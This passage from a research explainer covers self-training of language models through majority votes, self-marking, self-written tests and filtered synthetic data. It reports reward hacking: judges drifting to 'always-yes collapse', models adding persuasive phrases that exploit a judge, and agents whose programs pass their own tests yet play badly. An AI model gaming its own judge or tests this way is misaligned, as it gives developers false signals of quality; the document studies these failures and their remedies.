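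This is the same distinction between noise and bias that applies to users' replies. Let B be the number of problems in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority. Let ρ be the average cosine between the updates that the right answers would give for two different problems. It is 1 if the updates point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Let ρₑ be the same for the errors in the updates. If a typical error is as large as a typical correct update, the part of the batch update that points in a wrong direction has the relative size R, where

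R² = ε · ( 1 + (εB − 1) · ρₑ ) / ( 1 + (B − 1) · ρ )

and R = 1 would make it as large as the whole correct update. Suppose the majority is wrong on 40% of problems and ρ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with a right majority.

| Problems in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρₑ = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as the correct updates (ρₑ = 0.02) |
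|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

A larger batch averages out unrelated errors, even when there are many, but not errors that push the model in the same direction, because those add up just as the correct updates do.

#### The evidence for cancellation

Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that different rewards would produce from the same solutions. For five Qwen and Llama models, the update from majority-vote rewards pointed in the same direction as the update from the correct answers, within the margin of error and after allowing for the limited sample of problems. They also corrupted the correct labels for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. One flipped rewards at random, and the other flipped them according to solution length, favouring short wrong solutions over long correct ones.

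| Reward | Share of rewards that were wrong | Estimated cosine with the correct update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips based on length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips based on length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |

An estimated cosine can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling error. Flipping rewards at random did not harm the direction, but flipping the same number according to a rule ruined it. Self-certainty also did worse than voting, because it favours the same kind of writing on every problem.

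These comparisons included only problems on which the model had written both right and wrong solutions. When the researchers added the rest of the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated update direction for a very large batch hardly changed. But in the actual batch of 256, the part of the update pointing in other directions grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times the size of the correct update, so the cancellation was far from complete.

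Wilson and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with majority votes and once with the right answers. After 20 training steps, they tested each version on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Gain on MATH-500 | Majority votes | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

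Sharpening explains most of this result, since the model mainly learned from voting to give in one attempt what it could already find in 64. But the majority vote also became slightly more accurate, which sharpening on each problem separately can't explain. Among the 134 hardest problems, 66 started with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of those had a correct one by step 20. That is about three times as many as would change from drawing new samples alone.

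The experiment ran for only 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 in all, while SRT peaked on DAPO after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The models and settings differ, but Wilson and colleagues may have stopped before a collapse would have appeared. They found that errors from successive steps were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so some of the gain from wrong votes may not come from the votes.

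Their explanation is compatible with collapse, because a model that answers 1 to everything makes the same error on every problem. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widespread misconceptions, or when a model returns to the same questions until its errors accumulate. Both are likely in a chatbot's logs. If thousands of people ask for the tax deadline and the model usually says 5 April, the wrong votes won't cancel out.

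### The starting model matters

Most of the successes so far involve Qwen models and mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voting and self-certainty on more models and subjects, using 1,024 training problems. Only Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved with majority votes, on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates as it converged on a single output. Self-certainty led to collapse in every case, although He and colleagues had found it among the slowest rewards to fail once they tuned its settings.

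Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was among the models that didn't improve with majority votes, even though Wilson and colleagues found that rewarding votes and rewarding right answers push it, and four other models, in the same direction. Batch size may be one reason. Rahman and colleagues used batches of 64 problems, but Wilson and colleagues' figures imply that Llama needs about 200 before the signal shared across problems outweighs the differences between them. Qwen3-4B-Base needs about 50. Rahman and colleagues' explanation is that Llama tends to memorise answers instead of learning to work them out. When a language model checked Llama's correct solutions to mathematics problems, it often judged that the reasoning didn't support the answer.

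They tested this by changing what Llama-3.2-3B learned before reinforcement learning. Some versions first imitated full worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, and others imitated only the final solutions to the same problems. When rewarded by majority vote, only the versions trained on full reasoning improved substantially. The gains were larger still when Llama had also trained on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. This supports the view that voting brings out abilities a model already has. It doesn't prove that memorisation was the original problem, because the extra training in reasoning could have caused the improvement.

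He and colleagues test models by training them on majority votes and recording when the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%. Among seven models, those that took longer to reach that point also gained more from training on correct answers. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. He and colleagues say it needs no ground-truth labels, but measuring the accuracy of the rewards requires them.

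### Ways to delay collapse

The most direct remedy is to stop training in time. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and used the model's accuracy on them to decide when to stop. At that point, accuracy on the other tests was close to its peak. The training signal still comes entirely from the model, but choosing when to stop requires answers from outside it.

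Shafayat and colleagues also tried keeping only the easiest third of the problems. They chose these without knowing the answers, by taking the problems on which the model agreed with itself most. Accuracy then reached about the same level as training on the whole set with right answers, and it did not collapse after three passes. The reward quickly approached 0.9, which left little to gain from further agreement. They warn that longer training could still cause a collapse.

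A third remedy is to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels fixed. A model that starts answering 1 to everything then loses reward, because the labels don't change with it. Shafayat and colleagues found this much more stable and about as accurate as SRT at its best. But fixed labels may also slow learning. At step 20 of a run by Wilson and colleagues, the original model's majority answers were right on 33% of problems and the current model's on 35%, yet the old labels gave only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for fresh ones.

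Co-rewarding makes the vote itself harder to win by accident. As He and colleagues describe it, the model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and each has its own vote. The reward for an answer is

r = 1 if it matches the original question's majority + 1 if it matches the rephrased question's majority

An answer that wins only one vote because of the question's wording gets a reward of 1, and an answer that wins both gets 2. This should make training more stable when errors depend on wording. He and colleagues say the method is more robust, but it wasn't one of the five rewards they tested. It helps less when a misconception persists after the question is rephrased, as with the wrong tax date. A model that answered "1" to every question would also win both votes.

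## What happens when a model marks its own work?

A model can mark each draft of an email, even though a vote can't pick out the best one, and training can use that mark as the reward. The argument for this is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 3,127 takes a while, but checking that 53 × 59 = 3,127 takes a few seconds. If a model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them, it could improve by training on the ones it recognises.

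### How much can a model gain by checking?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea an exact form. Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y, and let s(y) be the mark it gives that answer when asked to check it. A function w turns marks into weights, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Selecting answers by these weights produces a new distribution:

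π_w(y) ∝ π(y) · w(s(y))

Let J be the average true quality of the answers from a distribution. The generation–verification gap is

gap = J(π_w) − J(π)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 400 are right. When it judges them, it passes 320 of the right answers and 180 of the wrong ones. Of the 500 that pass, 64% are right, compared with 40% of all the answers, so the gap is 24 percentage points. If it had passed 80% of both the right and the wrong answers, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room for improvement. Here that is 24 points out of 60, or 40%.

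If w(s) is exp(s/β), then π_w is the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective with the model's own mark as the reward. The gap therefore measures how much one round of self-marked training can gain, if training reproduces π_w closely.

Song and colleagues measured the gap for pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and marked each answer once. On school and competition mathematics, the medium-sized and large models always had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasons before giving a mark. The results were less reliable when the mark was just the probability of the word "Correct". For the smallest models, and for Llama-2-7B, the gap was zero or negative with nearly every way of marking, even though these models could solve some of the problems. With some ways of marking, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation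 used in pretraining.

Most models gained nothing on tasks that depended on retrieving information, or on reasoning problems beyond their abilities. This makes sense for facts, because checking a recalled fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. For example, a model that doesn't know the British tax deadline can't use its own knowledge to check the date it gave.

Even where there was a gap, it shrank to zero after a few rounds of training, however capable the model was, and the answers became less varied. One likely reason is that selection removes the errors the judge can detect. In the example, the judge accepted the 180 wrong answers that remain, and it will probably accept similar ones in the next round.

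### Two early results

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their own answers without outside feedback. The models struggled to do so on reasoning problems, and their performance sometimes got worse. According to *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), accuracy fell on every benchmark in the 2023 study.

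A few months later, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that self-marking worked. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 examples written by people and 1,630 examples of marking. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and marked each answer three times, on a scale up to 5. DPO trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average mark to the one with the lowest. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of self-marked training and 20.4% after two.

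The two results conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues' model improved on most kinds of request but not on mathematics or logical reasoning, and they conclude that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. The training also used outside judgments. An earlier version of the model produced the marking examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings, and they used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round.

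The model didn't keep getting better at judging either. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reported that the model improved at both marking and answering. A follow-up that ran for longer, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also had the model judge its own judgements. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this was meant to stop the judge from stagnating, because stagnation leads to reward hacking. In the follow-up, the judge's agreement with people rose from 57.7% to 66.6% in the second round, then fell to 63.0% by the fourth.

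"Self-rewarding" methods don't always have the model mark its answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a method that rewards an answer with the log-probability the model already assigns to it. This reward makes already likely answers more likely, much as voting does, so the guarantees don't show that a model can judge its own work.

Since 2023, researchers have put more effort into training models to check their own work. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge mathematical reasoning one step at a time, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics. Other researchers have used fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) write that systems that alternate between checking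 and revising have contributed to recent breakthroughs in olympiad and research mathematics.

A model without such training can still be poor at checking its own work. When Wu and Raghunathan had Qwen3-8B check and revise its own answers to difficult science questions, its accuracy barely changed. The model is small and the questions were chosen because it usually failed them, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

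### Shared errors and shared weights

Self-marking has two weaknesses that an outside judge can avoid. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) describes both in its account of training Cohere's Command R7B model to follow instructions. The method turns each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer has exactly three bullet points. The reward is the share of questions that the judge answers with a yes.

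The first weakness is that the model makes the same mistakes as a judge that it makes as an author. Suppose a model gives the right tax deadline 40% of the time and says 5 April otherwise. When it marks these answers, it passes half of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, because it treats 5 April as correct in both roles. Only 29% of the answers that pass are right, 11 points lower than before marking. The same judge might do well on other people's answers, but Dash and colleagues point out that it has to be accurate on what the model currently writes, where shared errors are most likely.

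#### Two ways to raise the mark

The second weakness is that the same weights produce the answer and the mark. Dash and colleagues describe the consequence in words, and a short calculation makes it exact. Write θ for the weights, π(y) for the probability of answer y and s(y) for its mark. Both depend on θ. The expected mark is

M(θ) = Σ π(y) · s(y)

To raise it, training follows its gradient, the direction in which M increases fastest as the weights change. By the product rule,

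∇M = Σ s(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇s(y)

The first sum makes answers with high marks more likely, which is what the developer wants. The second raises the marks of answers the model already gives, in proportion to how often it gives them and regardless of their quality. With an outside judge, s doesn't depend on θ, so the second sum is zero.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and the judge passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The expected mark is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60.

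| Change | New expected mark |
|---|---|
| 60% of answers are right instead of 50% | 0.64 |
| The judge passes 50% of wrong answers instead of 40% | 0.65 |
| The judge passes 10 points more of both kinds | 0.70 |

Leniency increases the reward more than accuracy does, and it is probably easier to learn, since the judge only has to say yes more often. It also reinforces itself. The reward for replacing a wrong answer with a right one is the difference between the pass rates for right and wrong answers, which starts at 0.4. As the judge becomes more lenient towards wrong answers, that difference shrinks, and so does the incentive to answer well. If the judge passes everything, the expected mark is 1 however bad the answers are. Dash and colleagues call this outcome "always-yes collapse".

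How directly training makes the judge more lenient depends on the method. Many methods treat each mark as a fixed number and follow only the first sum. The judge can still become more lenient under these methods, but as a side effect, because every update changes the weights that do the marking.

Dash and colleagues trained a model to answer and to mark answers at the same time, using the judge's own marks and no safeguards. The model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates. They say this is consistent with always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves every answer.

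### Learning to persuade the judge

Freezing the judge removes the second sum, but the model can still find answers that the judge scores too highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained on the right answers.

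Some of that gain may come from better formatting. The model had to put its answer in a marked box, and an answer that a program couldn't extract counted as wrong. Song and colleagues warn that training can raise a score by improving the format without changing the underlying answers. Even so, self-marking did as well as marking against true answers for a while, on problems that the judge could mostly check.

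When training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. They repeated the final answer many times, or contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these phrases exploit the judge's tendency to agree.

In shorter runs, the model reached similar accuracy whether its judge changed with it or was a frozen copy. With two other frozen models as judges, accuracy peaked and then declined, so shared weights can't be the only cause. Averaging the marks of the model itself and three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found solutions that most of these judges approved. As with users' replies, averaging didn't remove shared errors.

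#### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts then showed the judge the right answer for some of the training problems. Accuracy stayed stable through the longer training when the judge had answers to 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were enough. Suppose a judge that can't see the right answer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for a persuasive wrong solution and 0.90 for a plain right one. The logarithm of the first is about 0.1 higher. Suppose that when the judge can see the right answer, these probabilities become 0.001 and 0.99. The logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9, so the wrong solution loses far more than persuasion normally gains it.

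| Share of problems with the answer shown | Average reward, persuasive and wrong | Average reward, plain and right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| 1% | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 10% | −0.70 | −0.10 |

With these invented numbers, the right solution wins once the judge has the answers to about 1.4% of the problems. This works only if the model can't identify those problems, and here it couldn't because the answers appeared only in the judge's prompt. School mathematics also suits this method because each problem has one short answer that is easy to compare.

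### Agents that write their own tests

A model's marks for its own work can also become unreliable when its weights don't change. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could rewrite both the program and the tests it used to judge the program. The researchers also ran the programs on hidden games with slightly different rules, such as buttons that sometimes stick, and didn't show the model those scores.

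Seven models each wrote programs to play five games. All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play. Six of those 15 were only slightly worse, because they were in Pong, where random play scores −20.7 and the lowest possible score is −21. GPT-5.5's programs passed all of its own tests in every game, but scored 0 in Seaquest and −21 in Pong.

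Sometimes a model never found a good strategy, or found one and then overwrote it. In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program for Breakout scored 17.6 on the hidden games, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Throughout the run, the program passed close to 100% of the model's own tests.

Stricter rules for the tests didn't help much. In one condition the model could change its tests only to make them harder, and in another its tests had to show that the program beat a trivial one. Each rule lowered the final Breakout scores of four of the six models. A hard test can still cover the wrong situations, and a program that beats a trivial one can still play worse than the version it replaces.

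#### A sealed test

Guo and colleagues address this by comparing each new program with the current one on games that the model can't see or change. The system adopts the new program if its score is at least the current program's score minus a small allowance for chance. Otherwise it goes back to the previous program and tests. The system tells the model only whether its program was accepted. The final evaluation uses a different set of hidden games, so a program can't do well there just by fitting the first set.

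On Breakout, all six models had higher average final scores with protection than without it. Gemini-3-Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0 and GPT-5.5 from 7.4 to 15.2. Each average covers only three runs, and the runs varied a lot. Telling the model its sealed scores made results worse for five of the six models and no different for the other, perhaps because a model can aim at a score it can see.

Guo and colleagues ran a smaller test with four models to measure how much of the benefit came from the hidden games and how much from being able to keep the old program. Every condition allowed the same number of new programs.

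| Who decided whether to keep a new program | Average final score in Breakout |
|---|---|
| Nobody (every program was adopted) | 7.7 |
| The model's own tests | 13.9 |
| The sealed test | 15.4 |

The system achieved most of the improvement using the model's own tests, as long as it could reject a program and restore the old one. The sealed test added 1.5 points on average, but did slightly worse than the model's own tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its advantage was much larger in the main comparison, but that comparison didn't equalise the number of programs tried. There is therefore stronger evidence that the system needs some way to reject bad changes than that this check has to be external.

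There is also a theoretical limit to what internal tests can do. Let α be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and β the chance of accepting a harmful one. Guo and colleagues show that for any rule based on evidence the model can see,

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between how likely any piece of evidence is after a harmless change and after a harmful one. Suppose the only evidence is whether the tests pass, and they pass after 99% of harmless changes and 95% of harmful ones. TV is then 0.04, so the two error rates add up to at least 96%. No amount of careful reasoning about the test results can get around this. But the limit doesn't imply that internal tests are always useless, because tests that separate good changes from bad ones have a high TV.

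### What makes self-marking more stable?

Dash and colleagues added three safeguards to their method. The judge marks each item several times, which reduces random error. The judge also trains on labelled items. Some of the labels are known to be correct, and others come from its own confident verdicts on recent answers. Finally, a penalty lowers the judge's rate of yes verdicts on items in answers that have failed some part of the checklist.

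| Judge | Updates | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| IFEval's own fixed rules | 200 | 87.2% |

The fixed copy helps to separate the two weaknesses. It can't become more lenient, and the model's score didn't collapse. But it shares the model's errors, and the model didn't improve. Removing the second sum from the gradient therefore prevented harm in this case but gave the model nothing to learn from.

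With all the safeguards, the model gained about three points, much less than with stronger outside judges. This comparison is rough because the runs differ in length. The safeguarded run was a quarter as long as the run with the fall to 55.1%, so it doesn't show how long the safeguards would keep working.

The method also depended on outside help. Dash and colleagues list it as needing neither right answers nor a fixed outside judge, but they acknowledge that it relies on correctly labelled examples for the judge. The checklists came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. When GPT-OSS-20B did the marking, checklists written by the starting model led to a score of 75.1%, compared with 82.4% for those written by DeepSeek-R1.

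#### Teaching the judge with reference solutions

Wu and Raghunathan improve the judge first. A model finds mistakes more easily when it can compare an attempt with a correct solution, and their method, self-trained verification, relies on this. One copy of the model is given the solution and comments on the attempt. A second copy learns to imitate those comments without the solution, and also gets a reward for correct verdicts. After training, the second copy can check new problems that have no reference solution.

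Qwen3-8B then answered difficult science questions and revised its answers for up to 20 rounds of checking.

| Model and checking | Hard questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checking | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, checking without training | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, checking after training | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no checking | 23.6% | 8.0% |

The trained judge made a large difference, though the comparison with the bigger model is unequal because that model got no chance to revise. The gains on difficult mathematics were smaller but still clear. These results can be reconciled with Qiu and Agarwal's finding that models shown the right solution still missed most errors in unfinished work. The imitated comments only have to be better than those the model would write unaided, and Wu and Raghunathan's judge also learned directly from true verdicts.

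The gains depend on outside labels, since both parts of the judge's training use reference solutions or correct answers. Without this training, the judge's marks rose with each round of revision while accuracy did not change, so a model can get higher marks from a lenient judge just by revising its answers.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained the answering model to revise its work in response to comments from a frozen judge. Its first-attempt accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while the same amount of additional ordinary training on right answers gave no improvement. In another version, the model wrote its own comments and never saw a reference solution. On the hard and hardest problems combined, its first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, nearly as high as the 31.2% it reached with the trained judge.

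Wu and Raghunathan describe that version as not using reference solutions. That is true of the comments, but the reward still depended on whether the final answer was right. A lenient comment couldn't raise the reward unless it led to a right answer, so training didn't encourage the model to judge its own work too generously. Using a model's own judgement as advice during an attempt seems much safer than using it as the score at the end.

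#### Can a model manage without labels?

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing that a model can improve by marking its own work. One model plays three roles. It writes a question and a reference answer from a few documents, answers the question from a larger set that includes irrelevant ones, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. The researchers tested the method with 12 models on six long-document benchmarks. With inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, it raised the average scores of the pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters by 13.9, 14.4 and 9.1 points, respectively.

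No person labelled anything, but the set-up makes marking much easier than answering. The judge only has to compare a short response with a short reference answer, which the model wrote with access to the relevant passages. A fixed rule also checks whether the reference answer appears word for word in the response. A response earns the reward if either the rule or a majority of the judge's verdicts accepts it, and the judge trains mostly on cases where the rule and the majority agree.

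The reward for writing questions also discourages lenient marking. It is highest when about half of the answers pass and zero when all of them do, so a judge that passed every answer would eliminate this reward. These safeguards keep the marks tied to the reference answer, but that answer can be wrong. If the model misreads a document in the same way when writing a question and when answering it, its answer will match the reference and training will reinforce the mistake.

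## What does an external judge supply, and how much of one is needed?

SPELL needed no labels, but its model worked from documents written by others. Most of the self-training methods that held up over time had some outside help, even if it was only the correct answers to 1% of the problems. Information theory gives a reason to expect this, though the argument is easy to overstate.

Let T be the truth about some question, W a model's weights before training, and W′ its weights afterwards. The mutual information I(T; W) measures how much someone could learn about T by inspecting W. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Suppose training computes W′ from W and some random numbers R that have nothing to do with T. Anyone who knows W and R can work out W′, so

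I(T; W′) ≤ I(T; W, R) = I(T; W) + I(T; R | W) = I(T; W)

The term I(T; R | W) is zero because the random numbers carry no information about T, even when the weights are known. This is the data processing inequality, which means a model that trains only on its own votes or marks can't end up with more information about the truth than it started with.

Suppose two dates for the British tax deadline seem equally likely, and a model's preferred date is right 80% of the time. If the weights contain nothing else about the deadline, they hold about 0.28 bits of information about it. Training the model on its own votes can make it more certain of its preferred date, but won't make that date more likely to be right.

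The inequality applies only if nothing related to the truth enters the training, but in practice something usually does. A developer who tests 16 saved versions of a model against correct answers and keeps the best one adds at most four bits of information. Users' questions also contain information, even if the model grades its own answers. For example, a user who asks "Why did I get a penalty for filing on 3 February?" probably had an earlier deadline.

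### Information is not performance

The number 3,127 determines its factors, but most people would need time to find them. Similarly, a model's weights may imply a right answer that the model seldom gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this hidden knowledge. They argue that self-improvement makes existing information easier to use rather than creating new information.

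Models have hidden knowledge partly because they write one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with "A" (probability 0.6) or "B" (0.4). "A" has ten equally likely continuations, while "B" has one with a probability of 0.9. A model that always picks the most likely next token starts with "A" and produces an answer with a total probability of 0.06. The most likely answer starts with "B" and has a probability of 0.36. Finding the most likely answer can take an impractical amount of computation, but checking the probability of a given answer is easy.

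Huang and colleagues had seven models each write 50 answers to every question, then kept the most probable one. Across six tasks, this often beat picking the most likely token at each step, and fine-tuning a model on the selected answers preserved some of the gain. The method works only if the most probable answers tend to be right and the model already writes them often enough to appear among the samples.

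*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) goes further and has a model write its own practice problems and answers from short topic descriptions. The model improved more than it did with GRPO on the same problems. But the paper acknowledges that the method can only amplify what the model already knows, and that errors the model makes consistently still get into the training data. A model may therefore be able to teach itself to multiply more reliably but be unable to learn that a tax deadline moved last week.

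### Self-play has an outside judge

Self-play in board games looks like a counterexample. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started with random moves and was given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Within 24 hours of playing against itself, it was superhuman at all three.

But the rules decided who won each game, and AlphaZero couldn't change them. If W means only the weights of its neural network, the rules were an outside input to every update, so the inequality doesn't apply. If W also includes the rules, it implied the best moves from the start, and training was a very long calculation. AlphaZero's method was general, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

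Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, tried something similar with language models and no human-written problems. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict that output, and Python checks the prediction. In other tasks, the model has to find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. If it solves a task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for having proposed the task is

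1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

This favours tasks that are difficult but possible.

Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. The 7-billion-parameter model improved by 15.2 points on mathematics, although it had practised only on code. Python supplied no mathematical facts, so the model probably got better at using what it had already learned. The "zero" in the name refers to the lack of human-written training data, but Python still checked every answer.

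Python also checked only the programs. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained this way occasionally produced "concerning" reasoning, which the reward did not discourage.

### What a user's reply adds

By this standard, users' replies differ a lot in value. If a user runs the model's code and pastes in the error message, that reply is more useful than "Thanks" because it records what happened when the code ran, not just how the user reacted.

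Suppose half of a model's programs work, and users paste an error message for 90% of the broken ones and 5% of the working ones (perhaps because they made a typing mistake). Knowing whether a user pasted an error message then provides about 0.62 bits of information about whether the program works. Now suppose half of the model's tax answers are right, and users say thanks for 60% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Knowing whether a user said thanks provides only about 0.007 bits about whether the answer is right. It would take about 85 such replies to provide 0.62 bits, and more if the users share the same misconceptions.

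If users thanked the model for 50% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, their thanks would be as informative as if the two rates were swapped. But a developer who treated thanks as approval would train the model toward wrong answers. To find out whether thanks are more common after right or wrong answers, the developer needs some answers whose correctness is already known.

Even error messages aren't a perfect external judge, because a model could learn to write code that hides its errors. Hidden errors are still easier to catch than flattery, since users may notice that the program doesn't do anything.

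### Filtering a model's own output

If a model trains on its own output repeatedly, the output can get worse and less varied. Researchers call this model collapse, and it can happen without any reward for the model to exploit. Filtering the output before training on it can prevent this.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small network to calculate eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. The network got 20.2% of answers right, meaning within 1% of the true value, when it always picked the most likely next token. When it kept 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the one it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time. The network could often produce a right answer, but its probabilities didn't reliably identify which one it was, so the self-selection that helped Huang and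 colleagues' models didn't work here.

Feng and colleagues then trained new networks on the first one's answers. A network trained on ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times the original training data, was still worse than the first. When they kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

#### How good does the filter have to be?

The filter doesn't have to be perfect. Feng and colleagues worked out a condition for a simple case, in which a model sorts items into two classes and has unlimited data. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, φ the share of right answers that the filter keeps, and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. Training succeeds if

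p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

which is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ. In other words, most of the answers that pass the filter must be right.

| Filter | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Highest error rate it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Better | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If 70% of the answers are wrong, the better filter is good enough and the weak one isn't. When more answers are wrong than a filter can handle, the model learns the opposite of the truth. The filter has to be this good because there are only two classes, so every error on an item gives the same wrong answer. A weaker filter might be enough when errors are spread over many answers.

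A more capable model isn't always a better filter. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news articles, then trained it again on a selection of its own summaries. Selecting those closest to human-written summaries worked best. Llama-2's own selection also improved the model, but the newer Llama-3's selection was no better than chance, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries. Feng and colleagues explain that Llama-2 was choosing from a larger set of articles than it had trained on, so the articles brought in new information. They also found that the limit in the formula predicted which filter would work best. Estimating that limit takes some true answers, but far fewer than training on them would.

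#### Where repeated filtering leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly generates data, filters it and retrains on what remains. In linear regression, where training means estimating a set of numbers, they proved that the estimates can improve at first because filtering removes random errors. But in the long run, the estimates converge on whatever values the filter uses as the truth.

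Suppose the true value is 10, the filter is centred on 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the filter's centre.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 10.75 | 0.75 |
| Eventually | 11 | 1 |

The model ends up better than it started, but worse than it was after two rounds. If it had started at 10.5, the same filter would have made it worse from the beginning. A stricter filter only gets the model to 11 faster.

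Yi and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a network that draws handwritten digits. It started with 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on the tenth of its own drawings that a second network rated most realistic. It became nearly as good as a network trained on all 60,000 real images, while training on unfiltered drawings made it much worse. The second network had itself trained on the 60,000 images, so its selections passed on what it had learned from them. Filtering networks trained on fewer images stopped helping sooner, and some made the drawing network worse.

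### When the outside judge makes mistakes

A fixed, separate judge can still accept wrong answers, and reinforcement learning then makes those answers more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. The reward is the share of answers accepted, so it can rise while fewer answers are right. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%, the share of all answers that are right falls from 42% to 40%.

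In the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, answers with equal rewards keep their old ratio. Training by gradient steps can change that ratio, and Moya and colleagues identify two reasons:

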